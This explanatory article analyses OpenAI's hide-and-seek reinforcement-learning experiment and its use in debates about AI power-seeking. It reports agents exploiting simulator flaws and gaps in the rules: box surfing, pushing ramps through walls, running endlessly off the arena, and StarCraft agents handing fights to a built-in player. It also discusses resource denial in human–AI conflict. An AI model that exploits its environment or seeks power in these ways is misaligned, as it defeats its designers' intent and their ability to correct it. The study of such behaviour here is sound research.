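# Instrumental strategies and simulator exploits in emergent multi-agent behaviour

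## The hide-and-seek experiment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world, often as opponents. This world is usually simulated because learning can take millions of attempts. Agents sometimes win by using objects in ways the simulation permits but its designers never planned. Such behaviour can be described as an instrumental strategy, which earns no reward in itself but which an agent learns because it leads to reward. It can also be described as a simulator exploit, which works only because the simulation differs from the world its designers thought they had built.

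Much of the discussion goes back to a single OpenAI experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek several hundred million times in a simulated arena. The score depended on who could see whom and took no account of boxes or ramps, but the agents still learned to build shelters, climb over walls and ride boxes across the floor.

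### The arena and the rules

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move and collide. Each game, or episode, has 1 to 3 hiders and 1 to 3 seekers. They share the arena with 3 to 9 movable boxes (at least 3 of them elongated) and 2 movable ramps. The arena also has walls and rooms that agents cannot move, and its layout changes at random between episodes.

Each agent is a sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine at any step:

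- *Move*: the agent applies a force to itself along two horizontal axes and a torque that turns it.
- *Grab*: the agent binds itself to the closest object for as long as it keeps the action switched on.
- *Lock*: the agent fixes an object in place, after which only its own team can unlock it.

Agents can grab or lock only objects that are in front of them and within a small radius. An agent observes the position, velocity and size of objects, and the position and velocity of other agents, only when they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also receives distance readings from 30 range sensors around its body and observes how much preparation time remains.

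An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 per cent, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and -1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty if they go too far outside the play area.

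### Reward, dynamics and policy

The *reward function* is the rule that gives each agent a number at each step. The *transition dynamics* are the rules that determine the next state of the world from the present state and the agents' actions. In hide-and-seek, they consist of MuJoCo's physics and OpenAI's own code for grabbing and locking. The designers write the reward function and the transition dynamics. Training produces the *policy*, the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions.

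As Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the designer specifies a desired outcome and leaves open how the agent should reach it. Even a simple reward function can produce an elaborate strategy, because each action changes the situations that follow and the other agents also change their behaviour.

The formal name for such a setting is a partially observable Markov game. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the set of agents, the possible states, each agent's actions and observations, the transition dynamics, a reward function for each agent, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training tries to raise each agent's expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

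R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Baker and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.998. A hider that drags a box into place at the first step earns nothing for doing so. But at that step, a point scored 96 steps later, when the seekers start to move, still counts for about 83 per cent of its value (0.998⁹⁶), and a point at the final step for about 62 per cent. Moving the box can therefore raise the return even though the reward function has no term for boxes. All the tool use in the experiment is related to reward in this indirect way.

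The formula includes the dynamics as the code implements them but has no term for the physics the designers intended, so if the two differ, training responds only to the code.

### Training by self-play

The agents learn by *self-play*, which Zhang and colleagues describe as interacting with copies or past versions of oneself. Hiders and seekers share one set of policy parameters, and each agent's observations include its role. Each agent still acts only on its own observations and memory. In each episode, an agent has a 5 per cent chance of using an older version of the policy, a common precaution against learning to beat only the latest opponent.

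Baker and colleagues adjusted the parameters with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to a better return than expected and limits how far the policy can shift in one update. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return. During training the critic had access to the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agents. When the researchers restricted the critic to what an agent could observe, training with the same computing budget never progressed beyond the seekers' use of ramps.

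To explain why such a process should yield more than better running and chasing, Baker and colleagues adopt an idea from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs what a learner picks up. Leibo and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, coined the word *autocurriculum* for a sequence of challenges that learners generate for one another as they adapt.

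They illustrate this with the board game Go. If a single player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible, the best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, each side's progress creates a new problem for the other. A player that merely keeps trying to win ends up in unfamiliar positions because the opponent has changed, so it explores without any special incentive to do so.

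Leibo and colleagues caution that competition does not guarantee this. In rock-paper-scissors, adaptation can cycle through the same challenges repeatedly. A learner that forgets its old policies can also cycle in a richer game, which is a reason to keep earlier versions among the opponents. Whether an autocurriculum leads to new strategies depends partly on how many distinct ones the environment allows.

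### The six stages

Baker and colleagues counted six stages of strategy in hide-and-seek. In the first, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away, both crudely. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to use the preparation phase to build shelters. They push boxes together or against walls, shut themselves inside and lock the boxes, which the seekers cannot unlock. Hiders on the same team also divide the work, often bringing one box each.

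After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. The hiders learn to counter this after 10 million more. Before the seekers can move, the hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there and build their shelter a safe distance away.

The form of this ramp defence depends on what the rules allow. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena with one ramp and a fixed room in the corner, where agents could lock boxes but not ramps. There, the hiders pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors.

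The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because the hiders had apparently taken away the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall. The next strategy took about 270 million more episodes to emerge, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages combined.

After a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to use locked ramps, which they could not move but could still climb. A seeker drags a box to the edge of the play area, sets it beside a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then rides the box across the arena and drops into the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this *box surfing*. It is possible because the environment lets an agent move together with a box even when the agent is not on the ground.

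Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games, and the sixth stage, surf defence, at 458 million. In that stage, the hiders lock the spare boxes as well as the ramps before they build.

Surf defence protected the hiders less fully than ramp defence had. Their reward kept falling after they learned it. Baker and colleagues say this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box. Compared with a lone hider, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes during preparation, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Because reward can keep falling after a team learns a new skill, it is a poor guide to whether one has appeared.

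For this reason the researchers also tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked, in each part of the game. Most stages are clearly visible in these measurements. Box movement and locking during preparation rose when the hiders started to build, and ramp movement in the main phase rose when the seekers started to climb. The same shifts recurred in training runs with different random seeds. Box surfing produced the faintest change, a slight increase in box movement during the main phase that would have been easy to miss without recordings of the games.

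### What the episode counts measure

The episode counts are approximate. Ramp defence appears at about 110 million episodes in the account of the stages, but Baker and colleagues report 132.3 million for their default model in a separate measurement of training speed, or 31.7 billion simulation steps over 34 hours. The policy had 1.6 million parameters, which is small by present standards. The amount of experience behind each update mattered more than the size of the model, and training with much smaller batches of data never reached ramp defence. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the whole run of nearly 500 million games took five days, with around 4,000 games in progress at any moment.

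*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the AI lab MirroS, repeated the game with pretrained foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that bring knowledge from earlier training. The players saw the arena only through generated images. After each round, they diagnosed their failures and recorded the lessons in a playbook for the next round's agents. Shelter building and ramp use appeared within a handful of games, far fewer than in the original experiment.

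Those players already had some idea what a ramp is for, whereas the 2019 agents started with no knowledge and had to find each useful sequence of actions by chance before training could reinforce it. The 25 million and 100 million episodes therefore show how much training it took to discover shelters and ramps by trial and error, but they are weak evidence that the behaviours themselves are hard.

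During the delay before box surfing, the designers did not know that there was anything to discover. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages had not surprised the OpenAI team, and after ramp defence the researchers suspected that the agents had run out of new strategies. Baker told Benson that box surfing was probably the biggest surprise. OpenAI wrote in its own account of the experiment that the agents had found strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported".

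### Two descriptions of box surfing

Baker and colleagues describe box surfing in two ways in their paper. In their results, it is the fifth stage of emergent strategy, with the same standing as shelter building and ramp use. It defeats the previous strategy and creates the pressure that leads to surf defence. The claim that competition produced six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy depends on including both box surfing and surf defence.

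In their discussion section, however, Baker and colleagues report that the agents were very skilled at exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". They give three examples: seekers surfed on boxes without touching the ground, hiders ran away from the environment behind a shield of boxes, and agents took advantage of errors in the simulated physics. The researchers recommend research into environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

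In its Twitter announcement, reproduced by The Sociable, OpenAI likewise presented the six strategies as discoveries of complex tool use and said in the same sentence that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". Agents in other experiments have done comparable things. One of the five categories in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, covers models that learn to break the intended constraints of their training environment and so do things their developers thought impossible.

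Besides the six stages, OpenAI published a list of surprising behaviours, which Packt Hub summarised at the time. It includes hiders who run endlessly with a box, hiders who remove ramps from the play area by abusing the contact physics, and seekers who launch themselves by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Box surfing is the only behaviour on this list that is also among the six stages. Baker and colleagues give no rule for why it is grouped with shelter building while launching seekers and removing ramps are not.

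## How box surfing, ramp launching and other unplanned behaviours work

At each step of hide-and-seek, OpenAI's own code turns the agents' actions into forces and bindings between bodies. The MuJoCo engine then computes how everything moves, and the rules of the game determine where agents may go and who scores. An unplanned behaviour can have its cause in any of these places:

- *Engine fault*: the physics engine computes a motion that solid bodies could not make.
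- *Action-design choice*: the engine computes the motion correctly, but the designers gave agents a force or a binding that does not fit the game they had in mind.
- *Omitted rule*: the physics and the actions work as planned, but the designers left out a restriction they took for granted.

Agents can box surf because of a choice in the design of their actions. They can remove ramps because of an engine fault, and they can run endlessly because a rule was omitted. Ramp launching probably also comes from an engine fault, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

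### Box surfing

In box surfing, a seeker uses a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rides the box to the hiders' shelter. Only the ride would be physically impossible outside the simulator.

Box surfing combines two actions. The move action applies a horizontal force to the agent's body, and Baker and colleagues explain that it does so even when the agent isn't touching the ground. The grab action can bind the agent to the box underneath it with a weld, which prevents all relative motion between two bodies, according to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation.

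To see why this would fail in reality, suppose a 50 kg rider stands on a 30 kg box, and take gravity as 10 m/s². Together they press on the floor with 800 newtons (N). If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the floor can resist sliding with up to 0.3 × 800 = 240 N.

A real rider cannot move a box by standing on it and pushing steadily forward on a handle fixed to it. If the rider pushes with 400 N, the handle pushes the rider backward with 400 N, by Newton's third law. To stay in place, the rider's feet must push backward on the box with the same force. These forces are internal to the rider and box, and they cancel. A real rider could still shuffle the box along in jerks, because friction with the floor is an outside force.

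The simulated rider receives a force of 400 N that has no reaction on the box or the floor. For the pair, this is an external force, as if someone were towing them. Once it exceeds the 240 N of floor friction, rider and box accelerate together:

a = (400 − 240) / (50 + 30) = 2 m/s²

Starting from rest, they cover 9 metres in three seconds, which is half the width of the 18-metre square that agents are penalised for leaving.

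The rider has to grab the box to move it. Without the grab, friction between the two could push the box with at most 0.3 × 500 = 150 N. Shifting the box takes 240 N, so it would stay still and the rider would slide off. With the grab, the weld transmits 300 N to the box, of which 240 N overcomes floor friction and 60 N accelerates its 30 kg mass.

Dragging a box from beside it gives the same acceleration of 2 m/s² if agent and box both slide on the floor with the same coefficient of friction, because the total friction is again 240 N and the total mass is again 80 kg. In this simplified model, surfing is equivalent to ordinary dragging, except that the agent is on top of the box. Surf defence works because a locked box does not move, however hard the rider pushes.

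Ordinary running in hide-and-seek uses the same reactionless force. A real runner pushes the floor backward, and the floor pushes the runner forward. A hide-and-seek agent is a sphere with a force applied directly to it, so it can move without pushing against the floor. Chasing, dragging boxes and pushing ramps all depend on this force. On the floor this looks like running, so the designers would have had little reason to suspect it from recordings of the earlier stages.

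MuJoCo computes the consequences correctly. Its basic equation of motion is:

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here M is the inertia of the bodies, v̇ their acceleration, and c a term for gravity and the effects of rotation. The term τ contains the forces applied to the bodies, including those from the agents' actions, and Jᵀf contains the forces from contacts and other constraints. When two bodies touch, the contact force acts on them in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. The term τ contains whatever forces the user of the engine specifies, including the surfing force.

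Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. They quote a passage from OpenAI's blog that attributes surfing to the agents' "actuation mechanism", and add "in MuJoCo" in brackets. The addition is misleading because, although MuJoCo provides the means to apply forces, OpenAI's designers decided that the move action should push an agent that is off the ground. Baker and colleagues also list surfing separately from errors in the simulated physics.

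### Contacts that allow overlap

Ramp removal and ramp launching involve a different part of the simulation, which calculates what happens when solid bodies meet. A simulation advances in small time steps and checks for contacts at each one. A body moving at 5 metres per second, for example, travels 5 cm during a step of a hundredth of a second, so it can be inside a wall before the engine has computed any force to stop it.

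MuJoCo records the distance between two surfaces as positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. It then computes a contact force that pushes the bodies apart, perpendicular to the surfaces. A body pressing steadily against a wall sinks in until the contact force balances the push. A rough estimate can treat the contact as a plain spring with a stiffness of 40,000 N per metre, which is cruder than MuJoCo's own method. A push of 400 N then produces an overlap of 1 cm, and three agents each pushing that hard in the same direction produce 3 cm.

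This softness is deliberate. According to the MuJoCo documentation, all real materials deform a little, and the standard equations for perfectly hard contact with friction are much harder to solve. Speed matters a great deal when training needs billions of simulation steps. According to Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, that simulator also follows MuJoCo's approach, accepting small constraint violations in exchange for stability at large time steps.

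A small overlap is therefore normal. Problems arise when an agent can enlarge the overlap or benefit from the push that corrects it.

### Ramp removal by hiders

Hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles, as Inverse reported at the time. Dharna and colleagues add that the hiders did this at a corner of the play area, which put the ramp out of the seekers' reach.

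The corner probably matters because a ramp there presses against two walls at once. The walls push back in different directions while the hider keeps pushing the ramp into them. If the ramp sinks in far enough, the correcting force may push it out the far side instead of back the way it came. This explanation is inferred from how soft contacts generally work. Neither OpenAI nor Dharna and colleagues give the contact forces or the depth of the overlap.

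A solid ramp has passed through a solid wall, which is clear enough to count as an engine fault, but OpenAI's choice of settings could also have contributed. The MuJoCo documentation describes the time step as perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust, and a smaller step makes a simulation more accurate but slower.

Removing a ramp is better for the hiders than locking it, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp, which is how box surfing starts. With both ramps outside the walls, seekers can neither climb into a shelter directly nor get on top of a box. The published reward function for the main arena has no penalty for taking objects out of it, although Baker and colleagues did penalise agents for doing so in the simpler arena with a fixed corner room.

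### Ramp launching by seekers

The public record of ramp launching consists mainly of a one-sentence video caption in OpenAI's blog post, which Packt Hub summarised and which OpenAI also posted on Twitter on 17 September 2019. According to the tweet, which Tech Monitor (2019) reproduces, seekers who rush a wall with a correctly angled ramp can "launch themselves upward". OpenAI does not say how high they went, how often they did it or when in training the behaviour appeared. Dharna and colleagues leave ramp launching out of their account of the experiment.

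An agent's move action pushes it only along the two horizontal axes, so it cannot jump by itself, and any upward speed must come through contact with something else. In ordinary ramp climbing, that contact is with the ramp. The contact force is perpendicular to the sloping surface, so on a 30-degree slope its upward component is about 87 per cent of its magnitude.

A launch could occur if the ramp jams between the agent and the wall and the bodies overlap. Suppose the engine removes an overlap of 5 cm in a hundredth of a second. The bodies then separate at 5 metres per second, and if that motion is upward and undamped, the agent rises 1.25 metres. If the correction takes a tenth of a second instead, the speed is 0.5 metres per second and the agent rises just over 1 cm. The height therefore depends heavily on how stiff the contact is. According to the MuJoCo documentation's description of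 a solver added in September 2026, a contact too stiff for the time step would make bodies rebound on impact.

An agent could also launch off a ramp without any fault in the simulator. If it ran up the ramp fast enough, it would leave the top while still rising, as a skateboarder does. At 5 metres per second on a 30-degree slope, its upward speed would be 2.5 metres per second, enough to rise about another 30 cm.

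Two details favour the contact explanation. OpenAI's caption mentions a wall, which a skateboarder's jump doesn't need, and OpenAI published the video in a section on agents that exploit the environment or the physics engine "in an unintended way". Neither is conclusive, since the section also covers box surfing and endless running, which need no engine fault.

Tech Monitor describes the launch as a way for the seeker to get a bird's-eye view of a hiding opponent. Seekers score at every step when one of them can see a hider, so even a short look over a wall could add to their score.

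### Endless running behind a box

In early versions of the environment, the floor had no edge. Some hiders learned to grab a box and keep running with it to block the seekers' view.

Holding a box and running away both help the hider. The published observation rules do not limit how far agents can see, so a hider on open ground could be visible from far away. A box held in the right place blocks the view, but only until a seeker gets round it. Running keeps the seeker too far away to do that, and the preparation phase gives the hider a long head start. The hider can run for all 240 steps of an episode, while the seeker can run for only the last 144. If both start from about the same place and run in a straight line, the seeker catches up before the end only if the hider moves at less than 60 per cent (144/240) of the seeker's speed, so a hider slowed down by a box can still win.

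Accounts differ. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders held a wall and always won. Baker and colleagues mention boxes instead. OpenAI's caption, as reproduced by Packt Hub, also mentions a box and says the behaviour appeared only in rare cases. The experimenters' version is safer to rely on, especially as agents in the published environment cannot move walls.

This behaviour requires no physics error or odd action. The designers intended the game to take place in an arena, but the code did not include an arena. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers added walls to limit the space and then a penalty, presumably as a backup. In the published version, an agent that goes outside the 18-metre square receives a penalty of −10, equal in size to a hider's reward for ten steps of successful hiding.

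In a later test, Baker and colleagues removed the walls from some training runs to find out how much variety in the environment the six stages needed. With one hider against one seeker, training reached only two stages, and the hider ran away using boxes as movable shields. With teams of one to three, it reached four. When hiders can escape easily, the agents may not go on to build shelters and use ramps.

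Dharna and colleagues report a comparable case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of learning agents fights small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. Because the agents' rewards rose during training, the researchers had thought they were learning to fight. The researchers changed the code at the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer intervene.

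### A surprise with no reported fault

Baker and colleagues also tried a *food protection game*, in which hiders defend food instead of hiding. The arena contains only seven elongated boxes and 50 food pellets scattered over a central square with sides two-thirds as long as the arena's. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, every seeker receives +3 and every hider receives −3. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the three hiders can move during the first 100, and they cannot move during the last 60, while the two seekers collect food.

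After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers in a corner, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. During the preparation phase, two hiders pushed the frozen seekers into the corner while the third followed at a distance. The third hider then quickly fetched a box to close off the corner, leaving the other two a way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap more secure.

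Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising", but they report no physics fault. The seekers cannot act during preparation, but other bodies can still push them. The boxes and walls block movement just as they do when hiders build a shelter.

The geometry helps explain the result. The food covers four-ninths of the floor, so a fort around all of it would need a very long wall. A corner already has two walls, so a couple of boxes can complete the enclosure.

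Results from another variant of the game suggest that large forts are hard to learn. Hiders in this variant earned extra reward for eating food that reappeared at random places within a central square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion samples. With sides a fifth as long, this took 45 billion samples. With sides a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

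The researchers also changed the penalty that kept hiders away from the walls in the food protection game. It normally applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the trap appeared after half as much training, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the trap was harder to carry out and took twice as long to appear, but the hiders still learned it. They stayed near the centre and used an elongated box to push the seekers towards the corner.

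Baker and colleagues present the trap as further evidence that self-play can produce complex behaviour, and do not include it among the unwanted behaviours. One could argue that the designers omitted a rule here too, since children playing a similar game might object to anyone moving a player who has to stand still. Whether a rule is missing depends on what the designers meant to allow, which cannot be determined from the code alone.

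### Causes and repairs

The five behaviours differ both in their cause and in how well the available evidence supports it.

| Behaviour | What permits it | Kind of cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | The move force works off the ground, and an agent can grab the box beneath it | Action-design choice | Strong: the experimenters explain the mechanism |
| Ramp removal | A ramp can pass through a wall at a corner | Engine fault, perhaps made worse by settings | Good for the outcome, weak for the exact sequence |
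| Ramp launching | Probably a sudden push from overlapping bodies | Probably engine fault | Weak: a one-sentence caption |
| Endless running | The floor has no edge | Omitted rule | Strong, though accounts differ on details |
| Trapping the seekers | Agents can push frozen opponents | None reported | Strong: the experimenters describe several variants |

How researchers fix a behaviour is a poor guide to its cause. Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from weaknesses in the environment, and they classify some cases by the fix. They count endless running as an environmental weakness because the researchers changed both the environment and the reward function. They also write that the StarCraft case would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for handing over control. The agents' behaviour and the software gap that allowed it would have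 been the same either way.

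## What counts as an instrumental strategy and as resource acquisition

Hiders can keep seekers out of a shelter by locking a ramp at the edge of the arena or by forcing it out through the wall. These behaviours depend on different parts of the simulation but have the same effect, so finding the part of the software that permits a behaviour does not explain what the agent gains from it. Classifying behaviours by what they achieve requires asking what makes a strategy instrumental and what makes an object a resource.

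A strategy is instrumental when it helps an agent reach a goal but isn't rewarded itself, so the same action can be instrumental in one game and part of the task in another. Locking a ramp is instrumental in hide-and-seek because hiders are rewarded only for staying out of sight. If the designers had also given hiders a point for every locked ramp, locking would have been part of the task.

### Selection, adaptation and planning

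Calling a behaviour instrumental can be a weak claim or a strong one, depending on how the means came to serve the end:

- *Selected behaviour*: training made the behaviour more frequent because higher reward followed it.
- *Adaptive behaviour*: the trained policy also changes what it does when the available means change.
- *Planned behaviour*: the agent uses some model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses one because of its predicted result.

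A hider that drags every ramp it sees to the edge, even ramps that no seeker could use, shows only selected behaviour. An adaptive hider would leave the ramps alone if seekers lost the ability to climb. A planning hider could work out, the first time it saw a ramp, that a seeker might climb it.

Hiders began to lock ramps away soon after seekers had learned to climb them, which is when locking began to increase the hiders' reward. This timing is good evidence that training selected for locking.

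There is also some evidence that the policies adapt. They cope with a new layout in every episode, and Baker and colleagues report that they still work with slightly more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training. In the simpler arena, where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room instead. But those agents were trained separately, so this shows that training can find another means when the rules change. A single trained policy might not be able to do so.

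The experiment does not establish that the agents plan. The policy network turns an agent's observations and memory into a probability for each action, with no separate step that simulates what would follow. The network may have learned something like planning internally, but Baker and colleagues did not look for this. They still write that agents "intentionally" change their environment, which suggests planning, although their measurements mainly support selection.

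### What control of an object is worth

A *resource* is something whose control raises the reward an agent can obtain, or lowers an opponent's. For a single agent, the value of control is a difference:

value of control = V(with control) − V(without control)

Here V is the highest expected return the agent can get from that point on, given how the other agents play. An agent controls an object if it can decide where the object goes or who may use it. In hide-and-seek, locking an object gives more lasting control than grabbing it.

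Suppose one hider in a finished shelter faces one seeker, with no discounting. Each of the 144 scoring steps gives +1 to one side and −1 to the other. If the seeker cannot get in, the hider ends with +144. If the seeker can use a ramp and needs 44 steps to fetch it and climb in, the hider is out of sight for 44 steps and in view for 100, and ends with 44 − 100 = −56. If the ramp is locked but the seeker can still ride a spare box to the shelter, and this takes 94 steps, the hider ends with 94 − 50 = +44.

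| Situation | Hider's return | Seeker's return |
|---|---|---|
| The arena has no ramp | +144 | −144 |
| The ramp is free for either side to use | −56 | +56 |
| The hider has locked the ramp but not the spare box | +44 | −44 |
| The hider has locked both | +144 | −144 |

A usable ramp is worth 56 − (−144) = 200 points to the seeker, compared with an arena that has no ramp. Once the ramp is locked, access to the spare box is worth −44 − (−144) = 100 points.

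These values depend on V being the return an agent *could* attain. Before any seeker had learned to surf, a free box made no difference to the seekers' actual scores, but by the formula it was already worth 100 points because a better policy could have used it. In the real experiment, the spare boxes were also a resource that no seeker knew how to exploit during the long period between ramp defence and box surfing.

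### Denying a resource to an opponent

Compared with the second row of the table, locking the ramp gains the hider 100 points, and locking the spare box as well gains another 100. The second row is the right comparison because the hider cannot choose an arena without ramps, and the seeker will use the ramp if the hider leaves it alone. The hider has no use for the ramp itself. The hider's return is +144 both when the arena contains no ramp and when it has locked both objects away.

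The "without control" baseline should describe what would happen if the agent left the object alone, including what its opponents would do with it. The formula then covers keeping the object from opponents as well as using it directly.

In hide-and-seek, one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. The two can differ in games where the rewards are not opposite. For example, a shopkeeper who buys up a rival's only source of flour may lower the rival's income by far more than the purchase adds to the shopkeeper's own.

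Denying objects to the seeker also takes time away from building. Suppose locking the ramp and the box leaves a lone hider too little time to finish the shelter, and the seeker finds a gap after 120 steps. The hider then gets 120 − 24 = +96, which is worse than +144 but still 152 points better than leaving everything unlocked. A team of three can share the work and lose less building time, which fits the finding that larger teams locked more boxes.

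### Boxes and ramps in arguments about power-seeking

Writers on AI risk have cited hide-and-seek as a small-scale example of a much larger danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the worry that advanced AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. One step in the argument for this worry is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with many different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

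Carlsmith presents hide-and-seek as a case of rudimentary AI systems "discovering" (his quotation marks) the usefulness of resources. Boxes and ramps are resources in the sense that what the agents do with them can matter a lot to their reward, so both teams have an incentive to grab, move and lock them. The agents learned to respond to this incentive, although they received no direct reward for touching the objects. Carlsmith expects the same dynamic in more complex settings. If money, computing power or social influence would help a sophisticated AI agent reach its objectives, he expects its planning to reflect that.

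In a footnote, he extends the argument to denying resources to opponents. Hiders have no obvious direct use for ramps, but they still have an incentive to lock them up or remove them from the environment entirely. He adds that a similar dynamic could be relevant to conflicts between humans and AI systems.

The first of Carlsmith's two caveats is that it is unclear how much planning these agents do. His version of the convergence thesis applies only to systems that plan with a model of the world and can represent what they would gain from power over people. Hide-and-seek agents have shown neither ability. The case therefore illustrates the incentive, but the thesis also requires an agent that recognises it.

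Carlsmith also cautions that the trainers weren't trying to discourage resource-seeking, and that the set-up seems designed to test whether tool use would emerge. He had not investigated the history of the experiment, but the published account supports him. Baker and colleagues describe tool use as a hallmark of intelligence and contrast their work with earlier experiments that rewarded it explicitly. Two of the three kinds of action they gave the agents, grabbing and locking, exist only to control objects, and the hiders get 96 undisturbed steps to use them. Agents in this world are likely to find a use for the objects if there is one. The result is much weaker evidence about agents whose designers try to discourage resource-seeking.

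*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes a stronger claim. Its discussion of power-seeking uses hide-and-seek as evidence that AI systems have already developed instrumental goals, and says that tool use made the agents "more powerful". "More powerful" is correct by the value formula, since a hider with a shelter can obtain more reward than one without. "Goal" is harder to justify, because behaviour selected by training needs no internal goal, and the paper includes no caveat about planning like Carlsmith's.

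The difference matters for another of their concerns, *intrinsification*. An agent may come to want something for its own sake because it regularly leads to reward, as some people come to want money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple case from other research. An agent learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers put it in an environment full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A hider that kept locking ramps in an arena with no seekers would be comparable.

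*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the hide-and-seek example to illustrate power-seeking, which it describes as a tendency to acquire useful resources whatever an agent's goals are. But the agents in that experiment had only two goals between them, which were opposites.

### One goal or many

An object can be very useful for one goal and useless for another. A ramp helps a seeker look over a wall but does nothing for an agent whose reward comes from standing still. Acquiring ramps would be a convergent goal only if ramps helped with a wide range of goals.

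Hiders and seekers both learned to control the ramps, but this is only slight evidence of convergence. In a contest, each side has reason to deny the other anything useful, so both sides sought control of the same objects partly because their goals were opposed.

Baker and colleagues changed the hiders' rewards in two variants of the game, which give limited further evidence. In the *fixed-food variant*, they placed five food pellets close together near the centre of the arena. Each pellet could give the hiders one point per step, so food could be worth up to five points a step, compared with one for staying hidden. A hider could eat only after the preparation phase, when it was close to the food and could see it, and when no hider was in the seekers' sight.

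The hiders learned to lock the ramps at the boundary and build their fort around the food. Food consumption fell at first, as the seekers got better at chasing. It rose when the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. Controlling boxes and ramps thus increased the reward from food, which the original game did not include.

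This was still a modest change of goal. Food counted only while the hiders were hidden, so they had to solve the original problem first. The experiment shows that agents will move a fort to serve an added goal, but not that they would build one for an unrelated goal.

In the *dynamic-food variant*, food kept reappearing in new places within a central square, and the hiders had eight elongated boxes in an empty area with no outer walls. The hiders enclosed the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and sheltered only themselves.

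Baker and colleagues give no reason for this. The hiders may have been unable to build the larger fort. A square with sides a quarter as long as the arena's has a perimeter equal to one side of the arena, so eight boxes could close it only if each was at least an eighth as long as that side. For the square with sides a fifth as long, a tenth would have been enough. Alternatively, the larger fort may have been feasible and worth building, but training never found it. In the first case, control of the food region was unattainable and so added nothing to V, while in the second it was a resource the hiders failed to acquire.

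The boxes remained useful in a setting where the food region did not attract the hiders. They were also useful in the food protection game, where agents score only for food and not for hiding, because the hiders used them to trap the seekers.

Results from agents with a very different goal give less support to convergence. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with no hide-and-seek reward, only a bonus for reaching situations they had rarely visited. A lone agent moved boxes a great deal when the bonus depended only on where the boxes were, but agents moved them much less when it depended on everything they could observe. The drop may have more to do with the difficulty of exploring so many possible situations than with boxes being useless, but it shows that a learner doesn't always come to control the objects available to it.

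### Power as an average over goals

The value formula applies to one goal at a time. To study convergence, researchers have to consider many goals together. The best-known measure comes from the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues, who published it in 2021. As Thorstad sets it out, the power an agent has in a state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the return of the best possible policy from s, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the present state, leaves only the reward from later states. The factor at the front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

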